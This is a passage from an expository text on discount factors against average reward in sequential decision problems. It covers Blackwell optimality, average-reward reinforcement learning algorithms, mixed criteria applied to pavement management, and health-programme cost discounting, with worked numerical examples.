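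Suppose the dealer can spend a day putting up a roof that slows the cars' loss of value. With 30 cars in stock, the roof may well be worth missing a buying trip, but with one car it probably isn't. The best action now depends on the value of the stock, which the dealer could ignore when the rate of loss was fixed. A policy based only on the employee's location is no longer enough, and adding the stock's value to the state makes the problem much larger, because the stock can have a vast number of possible values.

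## A task that never ends: discounted against average reward

The wages and cars in the earlier examples lost value because of inflation or age. Other rewards keep their value, and some tasks have no natural end, such as routing internet traffic or keeping a data centre cool. A machine doing such a task receives a single stream of rewards, and its designer has to decide whether to discount it.

### Two loops

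Suppose a machine starts at a fork and chooses once between two loops. Loop A pays 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever, and Loop B pays 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. Each payment in a loop has γ² times the weight of the one before it, so Loop A is worth

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − γ²)

and Loop B is worth

2γ + 2γ³ + 2γ⁵ + … = 2γ / (1 − γ²)

The denominators are the same, so Loop B is better when 2γ is greater than 1, which means γ is above 0.5.

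| Discount factor | Loop A | Loop B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 9.47 |
| 0.99 | 50.25 | 99.50 |

The average reward per step is 0.5 in Loop A and 1 in Loop B. A machine with a discount factor of 0.3 therefore gives up half its long-run average reward to receive its first reward one step sooner. With a fixed number of steps and no discount, Loop A is better for one step, the loops tie at three, and Loop B is better for any other number.

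Splitting each value into two parts shows why Loop B must win once γ is high enough:

Loop A = 0.5 / (1 − γ) + 0.5 / (1 + γ)

Loop B = 1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 + γ)

The part with 1 − γ is the average reward multiplied by the effective horizon, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The other part depends on the order of the rewards. It approaches 0.25 for Loop A, where the reward comes early, and −0.5 for Loop B, where it comes late. Dewanto and Gallagher give the general form, in which a policy's discounted value is its average reward divided by 1 − γ, plus a fixed amount called the bias, plus a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1. When γ is close to 1, policies rank by their average reward, and the bias matters only if the averages are equal.

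### Why every finite problem has a threshold

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every discount factor from some threshold up to, but not including, 1. For the two loops, the threshold is 0.5 and the Blackwell optimal policy is to choose Loop B. Blackwell proved in 1962 that such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions.

The reason is that the ranking of policies can change only a finite number of times. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many stationary policies that pick one definite action in each state, and for any given γ one of them is best from every state. Each policy's value solves a set of Bellman equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, as both values for the coffee stall were. Two such ratios are either equal everywhere or equal at only finitely many values of γ, because a nonzero polynomial has finitely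 many roots. So there is a last value of γ below 1 at which any two policies change places, and whichever policy is best just above it stays best all the way to 1. For the coffee stall, that value was 15/22.

The best policy can change several times before that point, and can even change back. For example, a contract that pays 4 now and 10 in two steps is worth 4 + 10γ², while one that pays 13 in one step is worth 13γ. The first contract is better when γ is below 0.5 or above 0.8, and the second is better in between. An engineer who tried only 0.4 and 0.9 would choose the first contract both times and might wrongly conclude that the discount factor didn't matter.

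A Blackwell optimal policy always has the highest average reward, but a policy with the highest average need not be Blackwell optimal, because policies that differ only in their early rewards have the same average. Dewanto and Gallagher say that the average is sufficient in tasks where every policy keeps returning to every state. This is true if only one policy has the highest average, but policies can still tie in such tasks. Suppose a machine in Loop A could take 0.75 instead of 1 at the paying step, in exchange for a 50% chance of repeating that step before moving to the empty one. Its average would still be 0.5, but its discounted value from the paying step would be lower at every γ below 1.

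### No discount factor is high enough for every problem

Each problem has its own threshold for γ, which can be arbitrarily close to 1. An agent prefers a reward of 2 after n steps to a reward of 1 now only if 2γⁿ is greater than 1. For a delay of 10 steps, γ must be above 0.933. For 100 steps it must be above 0.9931, and for 1,000 steps above 0.9993.

The same thresholds apply when the choice is between endless loops. Suppose both loops last 101 steps. One gives a reward of 1 on its first step, and the other gives 2 on its last. The second loop has twice the average reward, but an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 chooses the first. A delay of 69 steps is enough to cause this mistake at 0.99, and 693 steps at 0.999. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* gives the example that a horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

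A designer could respond by choosing a discount factor γ extremely close to 1, but this makes learning slower and less reliable. We can see why by treating γ as the probability that a run continues after each step. At γ = 0.99, a learning program has to learn from runs that average 100 steps, with a standard deviation of 99.5.

Dewanto and Gallagher tested this trade-off with a program learning to cross a grid, where each move gave a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gave a reward of 1. The threshold discount factor was about 0.83. Higher discount factors slowed learning, while lower ones led to worse policies. A value near the threshold would have been ideal, but they point out that the threshold is hard to calculate even when the designer knows every reward and probability. It also varies between tasks of the same type.

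### When the agent cannot represent every policy

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) raise a deeper objection in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy from the rewards it receives, on tasks that never end and have too many states for the software to store a separate choice for each. The software then uses function approximation, in which a formula with a limited number of adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, determines the action in every state. Many policies cannot be expressed this way, often including the best one.

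Under discounting, a policy is usually defined as optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. Such a policy always exists if the agent can choose its action separately in each state. Naik and colleagues argue that with function approximation, the policies the agent can express usually don't include an optimal one, because one policy is better from some states and another is better from others.

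For example, imagine a robot that alternates between a red room and a blue room. Its camera cannot tell them apart, so it must use the same tool in both. The drill earns 3 in the red room and nothing in the blue one. The brush earns nothing in the red room and 2 in the blue one. At γ = 0.5, the values are:

| Policy | Starting in the red room | Starting in the blue room | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
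| Drill in both | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.5 |
| Brush in both | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1.0 |
| Drill in red, brush in blue | 5.33 | 4.67 | 2.5 |

The policy in the last row is best from both rooms, but the robot can't follow it. Of the other two, the drill is better from the red room and the brush from the blue room, so the definition doesn't determine which to choose. Picking a tool at random each time doesn't help, because using the drill more often raises the value from the red room and lowers it from the blue room.

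An optimization problem needs an objective, a rule that gives each candidate a single score so that any two can be compared. "Best from every state" is not such a rule, which is what Naik and colleagues mean by their title. The average reward gives each policy a single score, as long as it does not depend on where the agent starts. By this measure, the robot should use the drill.

### Why the discount factor drops out

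One way to score a policy is to average its values across states. Naik and colleagues suggest weighting each state by the share of time the policy spends there, so that the states where a long-lived agent spends most of its time count most. Surprisingly, the discount factor then no longer affects how policies rank.

Let d(s) be the long-run share of time that a policy spends in state s, and let g be its average reward. If the starting state is drawn at random with probabilities d(s), the state one step later has the same probabilities, and so does the state at every step after that. The expected reward is therefore g at every step, and the expected discounted sum is

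g + γg + γ²g + … = g / (1 − γ)

Dewanto and Gallagher reach the same result from the Bellman equation. A state's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Let W be the average value over the states the policy visits. Averaging both sides gives W = g + γW, because the next state has the same distribution as the current one. Rearranging gives W = g / (1 − γ).

The factor 1 / (1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest W also has the highest average reward, whatever the discount factor. In the robot example at γ = 0.5, the average of 4.00 and 2.00 is 3, which is the average reward of 1.5 divided by 0.5. For the brush, the average is 2, which is its average reward of 1 divided by 0.5.

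The identity also explains the mistake in the two-loop example. Averaged over both positions in the loop, Loop A is worth 0.5 / (1 − γ) and Loop B is worth 1 / (1 − γ), so Loop B is worth twice as much, even at γ = 0.1. Loop A looked better at low discount factors only because the machine always enters it just before a payment and enters Loop B just after one would have been due.

Not every discounted algorithm maximizes the average reward. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the discounted value of each action and takes the action with the highest value in the current state, without averaging over the states that the resulting policy will visit. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 after five steps, where the action such a method takes depends on γ. They allow that another algorithm could use discounted values to maximize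 the average reward, in which case γ would affect only how the algorithm works, not what it maximizes.

### Two scores for one series of rewards

The identity compares averages over states. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Marcus Hutter proves a related result that requires only a bounded series of rewards. He compares the average of the first m rewards, as m grows, with the discounted value of all rewards from step k onwards, as k grows. He divides the discounted value by the total weight of the remaining steps, so that a constant reward of 1 always scores 1. If both quantities have limits, the limits are equal.

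The theorem holds for almost any set of discount weights, as long as they never increase and have a finite sum. It concerns what happens as the starting date gets later while the weights stay fixed, not as a discount factor approaches 1.

Both limits have to exist, which is a real restriction. Loop A's average reward settles at 0.5, but at γ = 0.9 its discounted value on this scale alternates forever between 0.526 just before a payment and 0.474 just after one. With a constant γ, the discounted value can settle only if the rewards do, because each reward is determined by the discounted values before and after it.

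Hutter shows that the relation between the average and the discounted value depends on how the effective horizon changes with the step number k. If the horizon grows at least in proportion to k, the discounted value converges whenever the average does. If it grows at most in proportion to k, the average converges whenever the discounted value does. An ordinary discount factor has a constant horizon, so only the second result applies to it. Weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) have a horizon that grows in proportion to k, so both apply. Under these weights, Loop A's value is 0.475 from step 10, 0.523 from step 11 and 0.4975 from step 100, with swings that shrink as it converges to 0.5.

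The theorem doesn't make discounting safe. It compares two scores for the same series of rewards, but a designer has to choose between policies that produce different series. An agent that has settled into a poor routine may get the same low score on both measures.

### Reasons to keep a discount

Discounting does define an optimization problem if the designer fixes the probabilities of the starting states. Each policy then has one score, its expected discounted value from the start. According to Dewanto and Gallagher, this score is the objective of discounted policy-gradient methods, a large family of algorithms that adjust a policy's parameters step by step to raise it. The title of Naik and colleagues' paper is therefore too broad if it refers to every form of discounting.

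They anticipate this reply and reject it. They argue that in a task that never ends, the agent may never see its starting states again, so there is no reason to judge its whole life from them. If we do judge the robot from its starting states, at γ = 0.5, the brush is the better tool when more than 80% of starts are in the blue room, although it earns a third less than the drill in the long run. This objective is well defined, but it is a poor one for a robot that will run for years, and more reasonable for a robot that someone restarts every few minutes.

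A discount is also appropriate if it describes something real, such as interest or a chance of stopping. If the machine at the fork has a 70% chance of breaking down after each step, it can expect to earn 1.10 in Loop A and 0.66 in Loop B. It should choose Loop A, because it is very unlikely to survive long enough for the long-run average to matter. Naik and colleagues' argument does not apply here because it is about tasks that continue indefinitely.

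Even when there is no real reason to discount, a lower γ can make a good policy easier to learn. The program predicts rewards over fewer steps, so its estimates vary less from one run to the next. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a 2008 result by Petrik and Scherrer for tasks in which most steps give no reward. In these tasks, a discount factor below the threshold is likely to improve performance because it reduces estimation errors more than it distorts the goal. This is a good reason to use a discount during learning, but not to judge the finished policy by its discounted value.

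Dewanto and Gallagher conclude that maximizing the average reward directly has enough advantages to be worth using and studying further. The method has no discount factor to tune, and it is closer to how researchers usually evaluate their programs, by the total reward over test runs of a fixed length. They acknowledge that it lacks the guarantee that each round of calculation shrinks the error. Other techniques can compensate, such as measuring all values relative to one reference state.

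The case for average reward is strongest for tasks in which the agent can always recover from its mistakes. A machine that starts inside Loop A can never reach Loop B, so the average it can achieve depends on where it starts. Hutter notes that the real world contains many irreversible events, such as losing an arm. Average-reward methods that assume the same long-run average from every starting state can fail in such cases. The average doesn't reflect early losses, so a designer who also cares about those can add a discounted sum to it.

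### Programs that learn the average

An average-reward algorithm keeps a running estimate of the average and subtracts it from every reward. In Loop B, where the average is 1, the rewards 0, 2, 0, 2 become −1, 1, −1, 1. Their running total alternates between −1 and 0, so the algorithm can work with finite values without discounting.

The algorithm has to learn the average and the value of each state at the same time. After each step, it calculates an error equal to the reward minus the estimated average, plus the estimated value of the next state, minus that of the current one. A common version then adjusts both the current state's value and the average by a small fraction of this error. The method works reliably when the program stores a separate value for each state and action.

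With a neural network, the estimate of the average can become unstable. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, identify the error the algorithm uses as one cause. When values are stored in a table, each update changes a value by exactly the intended fraction of the error. Adjusting one value in a neural network also changes others, so the actual change can differ from the intended one. Errors in the average then feed into the next round of values and can accumulate.

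Rojas and Lee propose updating the estimate of the average reward from the change that actually occurred. They tested this on Breakout, an Atari video game, with initial estimates of −0.25, 0 and 0.25. The usual update could make the estimate diverge, and the new one reduced this instability. Over eight runs, the new update also led to higher game scores early in training. The test compared only average-reward methods, so it doesn't show that they are better than discounting.

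They also tested a compromise called reward centering, which subtracts the estimated average from each reward but keeps the discount. Centering removes the large part of each value that depends on the average. For the two loops at γ = 0.99, it would reduce the values from 50.25 and 99.50 to about 0.25 and −0.50, so the network would have much smaller numbers to learn. On Pong, another Atari game, both updates were stable, and the new one performed better.

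In *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) adapted soft actor-critic, a popular discounted algorithm that also rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied, to average reward. They compared it with three earlier average-reward algorithms, ARO-DDPG, ATRPO and APO, on six simulated robots that learn to move: HalfCheetah, Ant, Swimmer, Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. They measured the mean total reward over ten test episodes and averaged it over 20 training runs with different random seeds.

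Overall, the new algorithm learned fastest and reached the best final performance. The baselines made no meaningful progress on some of the harder robots, including Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. Adamczyk and colleagues present the scores as learning curves, without a table of final values. They did not compare their algorithm with RVI-SAC, a 2024 average-reward version of soft actor-critic that they learned of only after submitting the paper.

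Their algorithm also outperformed the original discounted version on the robots they tested. They note that the two algorithms have different objectives. The discounted version learns to maximize a discounted sum of rewards, but researchers judge it, like most discounted algorithms, by total reward.

The gap between these two goals can be large, as it is on the Swimmer task. Discounted soft actor-critic earned a low total reward there with the common default of γ = 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. Adamczyk and colleagues found that it could solve the task with a carefully tuned γ, but small changes in γ had a large effect. The average-reward algorithms did well with no discount factor to tune. This is good evidence that a default discount can be wrong for a particular task, but we can't tell from one robot how often that happens.

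Average reward can also be a misleading goal if the rewards are badly designed. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) describes such a case with Hopper, a one-legged robot meant to hop forwards. Training is usually split into episodes with a time limit. When the researchers removed the limit and let training continue after each fall, most runs achieved a higher average reward than the usual setup but a much lower total reward per episode, under 1,000.

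The robot could earn the highest average by diving forwards, falling over and starting again, because a dive is faster than a hop. The average per step doesn't depend on how long each attempt lasts, while the total per episode tends to be higher if the robot stays upright. The researchers removed a constant reward the robot received at every step and added a penalty for falling. Training without a time limit then worked as well as the usual setup. Similar changes worked for Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, with penalties of 100, 50 and 50 for each fall.

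## A road network judged on costs now and condition in the long run

An objective is a mixed criterion if it adds a discounted sum to a long-run average, or if it adds streams with different discount factors. Feinberg and Shwartz date the first two papers on mixed criteria to 1982. One of them, *A Statewide Pavement Management System* by Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, describes a system for choosing the maintenance of every mile of Arizona's 7,400-mile highway network.

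The Federal Highway Administration's *Pavement Management Rehabilitation Programming* (1983) describes how the state tracked the condition of its roads. Crews measured roughness and cracking every year. The state sorted its one-mile segments into nine categories by traffic and climate, and into 120 possible conditions. A mile was in good condition for roughness if it scored below 165 inches per mile on a ride meter, and in poor condition above 255. As with the coffee machine, the probability of each next condition was known for every current condition and action. According to *20/30 Hindsight* (1996), the department then used linear programming, a standard method for finding the cheapest plan that satisfies a set of limits. Here the limits were a minimum share of roads in acceptable condition and a maximum share in unacceptable condition.

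Golabi and colleagues report that the system saved $14 million in its first fiscal year, 1980–81, almost a third of Arizona's preservation budget. They forecast savings of another $101 million over the next four years. These are the developers' own figures, and they don't show how much the mixed criterion contributed. Better timing alone can save a lot. Johnson, Connor and Kulkarni describe a similar system in *Organizational Implementation and Application of Alaska's Pavement Management System*, with a projected saving of about 12% a year. They think most of the saving came from repairing the individual miles that needed work. The state had previously resurfaced whole stretches because it had built them at the same time.

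The Alaskan system also shows why a road agency might want two scores. It had a long-term policy, which held the share of roads in each condition steady and needed the same budget every year, and a short-term policy for reaching that steady state from the roads' current condition. Managers had to decide how long the transition should take. They couldn't use the long-run average to choose, because it is the same whether the transition takes 6 years or 60. But a 6-year transition cost about 20% more than a 10-year one, and the managers chose 10 years.

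Arizona later replaced its original software. *Development and Implementation of Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) Pavement Management System* (Zaghloul, Helali and Bekheet, 2006) reports that the probabilistic tools had been adequate for their original purpose, but the department now wanted to plan routine maintenance with the same software.

### Two rooms and no best policy

A small example shows what can go wrong when an agent adds a discounted sum to an average. An agent starts in room A. At each step it can stay and receive 1, or leave permanently for room B, where it receives 1 at that step and every later step. Its score is the discounted sum of its rewards from room A, with a discount factor of 0.9, plus its average reward from room B.

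If the agent stays for N steps and then leaves, room A contributes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … for N terms, which is 10(1 − 0.9^N). Room B contributes 1, because a finite number of steps elsewhere has no effect on a long-run average. The score is therefore

10(1 − 0.9^N) + 1

| Steps in room A | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 7.51 |
| 22 | 10.02 |
| 50 | 10.95 |
| 100 | 10.9997 |
| Forever | 10.00 |

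Leaving one step later always raises the score a little, so there is no best step at which to leave. The score approaches 11 as the agent leaves later, but no policy reaches it. Never leaving is worse than leaving at step 22 or any later step, because an agent that never leaves gets nothing from room B.

Every policy for the road network has a finite score, and any two are easy to compare, but no policy is best because there is always a better one. This differs from the worker's endless choice of wages, which had a best policy even though the totals were infinite.

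Changing the relative weight of the two parts doesn't remove the incentive to postpone. If room B's average counted for only a hundredth as much, leaving after at least 66 steps would still be better than never leaving. If it counted a hundred times as much, the agent would still gain by waiting one more step. A road agency with this objective could always raise its score by delaying a permanent improvement another year, and a health agency can face the same problem.

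A best policy exists for every finite horizon. Suppose the agent has T steps in all, and room B's average is its total reward divided by T. Each step of delay lowers that average by 1/T, so the agent should stay only while 0.9^N is greater than 1/T. With 100 steps it should leave at step 44, with 1,000 at step 66, and with 10,000 at step 88. The best time to leave moves later without limit as T grows, and with an infinite horizon a step of delay doesn't lower the average.

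The Alaskan managers avoided endless postponement by setting the length of the transition themselves. Arizona's minimum standards can prevent it too if they apply from a definite year, because the agency must then bring the roads up to standard by that year.

### Random choices and near-best policies

Krass, Filar and Sinha (1992), in *A Weighted Markov Decision Process*, studied a weighted sum of a discounted reward and a long-run average reward. They found that a best policy might not exist. They also found that randomized stationary policies can do better than those that always choose the same action in the same state, and that policies that change with the date can do better than both.

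The two rooms show why randomness can help. Without it, a stationary policy can only tell the agent to leave at once, for a score of 1, or never, for a score of 10. Now suppose the agent leaves with probability q at every step. It is certain to leave eventually, so room B contributes its full 1, and the expected score is

(1 − q) / (0.1 + 0.9q) + 1

The score is 10.08 with a 1% chance of leaving and 10.90 with a 0.1% chance. Any probability above zero and below about 1.1% gives a higher score than staying forever. A stationary policy cannot depend on how many steps have passed, but a small random chance of leaving makes the average delay long.

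An agency can apply a randomized rule to a road network without choosing miles at random. If the rule gives each mile in a given condition a 30% chance of being resurfaced, the agency can resurface 30% of those miles, with the same expected cost and road condition.

Randomizing cannot always make up for ignoring the date. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and the agent presses one at each step. The first adds a reward of 1 to a stream with a discount factor of 0.9, and the second adds a reward of 1 to a stream scored by its long-run average. The machine never changes, so a stationary policy can only press the first button with a fixed probability p. Its expected total score is 10p + (1 − p), which is at most 10. An agent that presses the first button 100 times and the second from then on scores almost 11.

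That plan has the same form as the near-best policies that Krass and colleagues compute. The user sets a tolerance ε, and the algorithm finds a policy whose score is within ε of the least upper limit, which is 11 for the two rooms. The policy may change with the date at first but is stationary from some step on. In the two rooms, the agent can leave at step 44 for a tolerance of 0.1 and at step 66 for a tolerance of 0.01. Feinberg later showed that such policies need no randomness, as Feinberg and Shwartz explain.

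For most practical purposes, a policy within 0.01 of the limit is good enough. But the tolerance then determines when the agent leaves, and the objective doesn't specify one. A planner who tightens it from 0.1 to 0.01 delays the departure from step 44 to step 66 and gains less than 0.1.

### Replacing the average with a slow discount

Feinberg and Shwartz consider a sum of discounted streams more natural and easier to work with than a discounted sum plus an average. A stream with a discount factor close to 1 can represent the long-term goal, and a best policy then exists if there are finitely many states and actions.

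Suppose room B's stream has a discount factor of 0.99 and pays 0.01 a step. An agent that goes there immediately receives 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1 in total, the same as room B contributed before. The difference is that waiting now has a cost. An agent that leaves after N steps scores

10(1 − 0.9^N) + 0.99^N

The agent should leave room A at the first step where room B gives the larger discounted reward. At step n, the discounted reward is 0.9^n in room A and 0.01 × 0.99^n in room B. These are 0.00636 and 0.00617 at step 48, and 0.00573 and 0.00611 at step 49. The best policy is therefore to stay for steps 0 to 48 and leave at step 49, for a score of 10.554.

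The score doesn't depend much on exactly when the agent leaves. Leaving at step 40 gives 10.521 and leaving at step 60 gives 10.529. Whether the agent leaves at all matters more, since staying forever gives 10.

As with the worker's switch between wages, the horizon does not change when the agent should leave. Delaying by one step loses exactly one payment from room B, however many payments come later, so the agent should leave at step 49 whether it has 60 steps or a million.

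A random exit no longer helps. If the agent leaves with probability q at each step, its expected score is

(1 − q) / (0.1 + 0.9q) + q / (0.01 + 0.99q)

This score falls as q rises from zero, to 9.99 at q = 0.1% and 9.59 at q = 1%, because leaving early gives up too much of room A's reward and leaving late now reduces the value of room B. The highest score for any stationary policy, randomized or not, is therefore 10, which is 0.55 below the best policy's score. Feinberg and Shwartz's *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994) contains the general result that stationary policies can fall short of the best by a fixed amount, even with finitely many states and actions.

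The original difficulty returns as room B's discount factor moves closer to 1. In the table below, room B's payment shrinks as its discount factor rises, which keeps the room worth 1 to an agent that goes there immediately.

| Discount factor in B | Payment in B | Best step to leave | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 49 | 10.554 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 67 | 10.927 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 88 | 10.990 |

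The score approaches 11 and the best date keeps moving later. For a single stream, a Blackwell optimal policy stays best as the discount factor approaches 1. But the best policy may keep changing when there are two streams and one factor stays at 0.9 while the other approaches 1. An agency that replaces an average with a discount factor near 1 gets a definite answer, but it should check how much that answer changes between 0.99 and 0.999.

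### Finding the date when the policy settles

In their 1994 paper, Feinberg and Shwartz prove that a problem with finitely many states and actions, scored by a sum of discounted streams, has a best policy that depends only on the current state and the date. From some date on, this policy is stationary, meaning it depends only on the state, and it uses only actions that are best for the slowest-decaying stream on its own.

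This is because the faster stream loses weight relative to the slower one. In the two rooms, the ratio of their weights at step n is (0.9/0.99)^n, or about 0.909^n. It is 1 at step 0, 0.39 at step 10 and 0.00007 at step 100. Eventually, a mistake in the slower stream loses the agent more than it could gain from the faster one.

*Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007) sets out the algorithm based on this argument. The algorithm begins with only the slowest-decaying stream. For the two rooms, this is room B's stream, and the best action in room A is to leave at once, which is worth 1.

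Next, we find the smallest loss from a single mistake in that stream. If the agent stays in room A for one step and then leaves, the stream is worth 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, a loss of 0.01. The agent has no choice in room B, so this is the only mistake to consider.

Now compare this loss with the most that the other stream could offer. Room A's stream is worth 10 to an agent that stays forever and 0 to one that leaves immediately, a difference of 10. At step n, the mistake costs at least 0.99^n × 0.01, while the agent can gain at most 0.9^n × 10 from the faster stream. The mistake can no longer be worthwhile once

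0.01 > (0.9/0.99)^n × 10

This first holds at step 73. If there are more than two streams, the right-hand side has one such term for each faster stream.

The agent is therefore certain to leave if it is still in room A at step 73. The last part of the algorithm works backwards from there, as the owner of the coffee stall did from closing day, to find out whether the agent should leave earlier. At step 72, staying would earn 0.0005 in room A and lose 0.0049 in room B, so leaving is better. Leaving is also better at steps 49 to 71, but staying is better at steps 0 to 48.

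The bound is 24 steps later than the true date because it combines the smallest possible loss with the largest possible gain, and no single choice in room A has both. Staying for one more step loses 0.01 in the slow stream but gains only 1 in the fast one, before discounting. Staying forever gains 10 but loses everything from room B. The bound is still useful because it leaves 73 steps to check instead of infinitely many.

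The step at which the policy stops changing depends mainly on how close the discount factors are. If room A's factor were 0.95 instead of 0.9, the agent should leave at step 112, and at 0.98 it should leave at step 454. When the factors are this close, a policy that is stationary in the long run can still change within any period a planner cares about.

Sometimes two actions are equally good for the slowest stream. In one of Carmon's examples, an agent can stay downstairs for a reward of 6 per step, or move upstairs, which gives 0 at that step and 8 at every later one. With a discount factor of 0.75, each choice is worth 24. The algorithm then keeps the tied actions, drops the slowest stream and repeats the calculation with the next slowest. If that stream has a discount factor of 0.25 and gives 100 per step upstairs, moving is worth 33.3 and staying is worth 0, so the agent should move.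 The algorithm stops when each state has only one action left or no streams remain. If some actions are still tied, the agent can choose any of them.

Changing the slowest stream's factor very slightly, say from 0.75 to 0.7499, will usually break a tie and avoid the second round. This is because, as Carmon shows, ties occur at only a finite number of discount factors below any limit short of 1, unless the tied policies have the same value at every factor. But a tiny change also makes the loss from a mistake tiny, which pushes back the date by which the policy must settle. In the two-room calculation, each tenfold reduction in the smallest loss would add about 24 steps. As the change shrinks towards zero, that date goes to infinity.

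### Making the date part of the state

Feinberg and Shwartz's trick is to treat each pair of a state and a date as a new state, and the two rooms show how it works. The new version uses 0.99 as the only discount factor and adjusts the rewards to make up for the difference. Room B still gives a reward of 0.01 at every step. Room A gives (0.9/0.99)^n at step n, which is 1 at first, then 0.909, 0.826 and so on. Discounting Room A's rewards at 0.99 gives 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, as before, so every policy has the same score in both versions.

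The new problem has one discount factor, so the standard theory applies, and a best policy exists that chooses a definite action in each state, where a state is now a room and a time step. In the original problem, the agent can therefore act optimally using only its current room and time step, without randomizing or keeping a record of its earlier actions.

There are infinitely many dates, so even two rooms become infinitely many states. The trick shows that a best policy exists, and the bound from the algorithm makes it possible to calculate one. A road model with 120 conditions and a bound of 73 years would have 8,760 pairs of condition and date to work through. After those 73 years, a single rule for each condition would be enough.

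A long-run average causes trouble for this trick, which works by multiplying each payment by its weight. No single payment has any weight in a long-run average. Only an infinite number of payments can change the score, so there is no weight to assign to a payment on a particular date.

Software that learns its policy can use the same device. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, trace one version to Pardo and colleagues, who in 2018 improved the results of existing algorithms by adding the time to the state in tasks with a fixed number of steps. Chen and Allen study problems in which the discount rate, the rewards and the effects of actions can all change with the date, and they treat a policy as a set of rules, one for each step. In their test on a grid whose rules changed over time, their versions of Q-learning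 found the best route, while standard Q-learning, which ignores the date, did not. The changes on the grid came from the environment rather than from a sum of two reward streams, but an agent with two streams would also need to know the date.

### When the policy never settles

The theorem requires each stream to have a constant discount factor. Carmon changes the upstairs example to show that it isn't enough for one stream's weights to decay more slowly than the other's. Let the first stream's weights be the average of 0.75^n and 0.25^n. Under this stream alone, staying downstairs is better, by 16 to 13.3. The two choices still tie under the 0.75 part, so the whole difference comes from the 0.25 part.

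The second stream has weights of 0.25^n and a payment of 100 upstairs. By moving at step n, the agent gains 33.3 × 0.25^n in this stream and loses 2.7 × 0.25^n in the first. Both amounts shrink at the same rate, so moving is better at every date when the two streams are added. The best policy therefore settles on moving, which is the wrong action for the slower stream.

With less regular weights, the best policy may never become stationary. Carmon gives an example with one stream, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two loops. The short loop takes two steps and gives a reward of 3 at the start, while the long one takes four steps and gives a reward of 4 at the start. The weights are 0.45^n, doubled at every sixth step starting with step 0, and they still fall at every step. Always taking the short loop scores 6.79 and always taking the long one scores 8.17. Alternating between them,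 with the long loop first, scores 8.19, because the agent then starts a long loop on every doubled step. The gain is small, but Carmon proves that no policy that is stationary from some step on can be best in this example.

The result can fail when there are infinitely many states, even if every discount factor is constant. Suppose there are infinitely many copies of the two rooms, and the agent starts in one of them. In copy k, room B gives a reward of 0.01/k per step. The agent should leave copy 1 at step 49, copy 100 at step 97 and copy 10,000 at step 145. The best step to leave grows without limit as k increases, so there is no step by which the agent should have left every copy. In the algorithm, the loss from a mistake is 0.01/k, which gets arbitrarily close to zero, so the calculation gives no bound.

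Road roughness can take any value on a continuous scale, which would give a pavement model infinitely many states. Arizona's engineers kept the number of states finite by sorting roughness and cracking into a few bands each. An infinite list of possible actions can cause the same problem as infinitely many states.

Near-best policies are still available if all the rewards stay within fixed limits. Carmon's method finds a date after which all the remaining rewards, once discounted, are too small to matter. The planner works backwards from that date to find the best early actions, and uses any stationary policy afterwards. This works with infinitely many states and with irregular weights, as long as the weights shrink at least as fast as some constant discount factor. However, the calculation is longer. For the original two rooms, guaranteeing a score within 0.01 of the best takes a plan of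 459 steps, while the exact algorithm needs 73.

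## Health programmes whose costs are discounted and whose benefits are not

Health agencies also assess programmes on two streams, the money they cost and the health they add. Many agencies measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poor health counts as less. They compare programmes by cost per QALY and look for a low figure. They state discounts as yearly rates, and a rate of 3.5% corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.966 per year.

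Keeler and Cretin (1983), in *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects*, argued that an agency that discounts a health programme's costs but not its benefits will always have a reason to delay the programme. Discounting costs is routine, but many people think it is wrong to discount health, because a year of life seems to matter as much in 2050 as today.

### A programme that looks better every year it waits

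Suppose a programme costs £1 million and saves 100 life-years, whichever year it runs. The agency discounts costs at 3.5% a year but does not discount life-years. If the programme runs now, it costs £10,000 per life-year. If it runs next year, the £1 million has a present value of £966,184 and the 100 life-years still count in full, so the cost falls to £9,662 per life-year. If it runs in twenty years, the cost is £5,026 per life-year.

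If the agency has to run the programme within twenty years, the best choice under the rule is to wait until year 20. Without a deadline, there is no best policy, as in the two-room example, because every starting date is worse than the one after it. An agency that keeps following the rule never starts the programme, so it saves nobody.

The argument holds only if the power to produce the benefit "does not diminish too quickly over time". In this example, the limit is a loss of about 3.4% a year. If the programme saved 2% fewer life-years with each year of delay, waiting a year would still cut the cost, to £9,859, but if it saved 5% fewer, waiting would raise the cost to £10,170. A vaccination campaign against an epidemic that is already spreading would lose far more than 3.4% a year, so the agency should start it at once.

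Discounting life-years does not solve the problem if their discount rate is still lower than the rate for costs. The table shows the cost per discounted life-year at three discount rates for health, with costs always discounted at 3.5%.

| Start | Health at 0% | Health at 1.5% | Health at 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| After 1 year | £9,662 | £9,807 | £10,000 |
| After 20 years | £5,026 | £6,769 | £10,000 |
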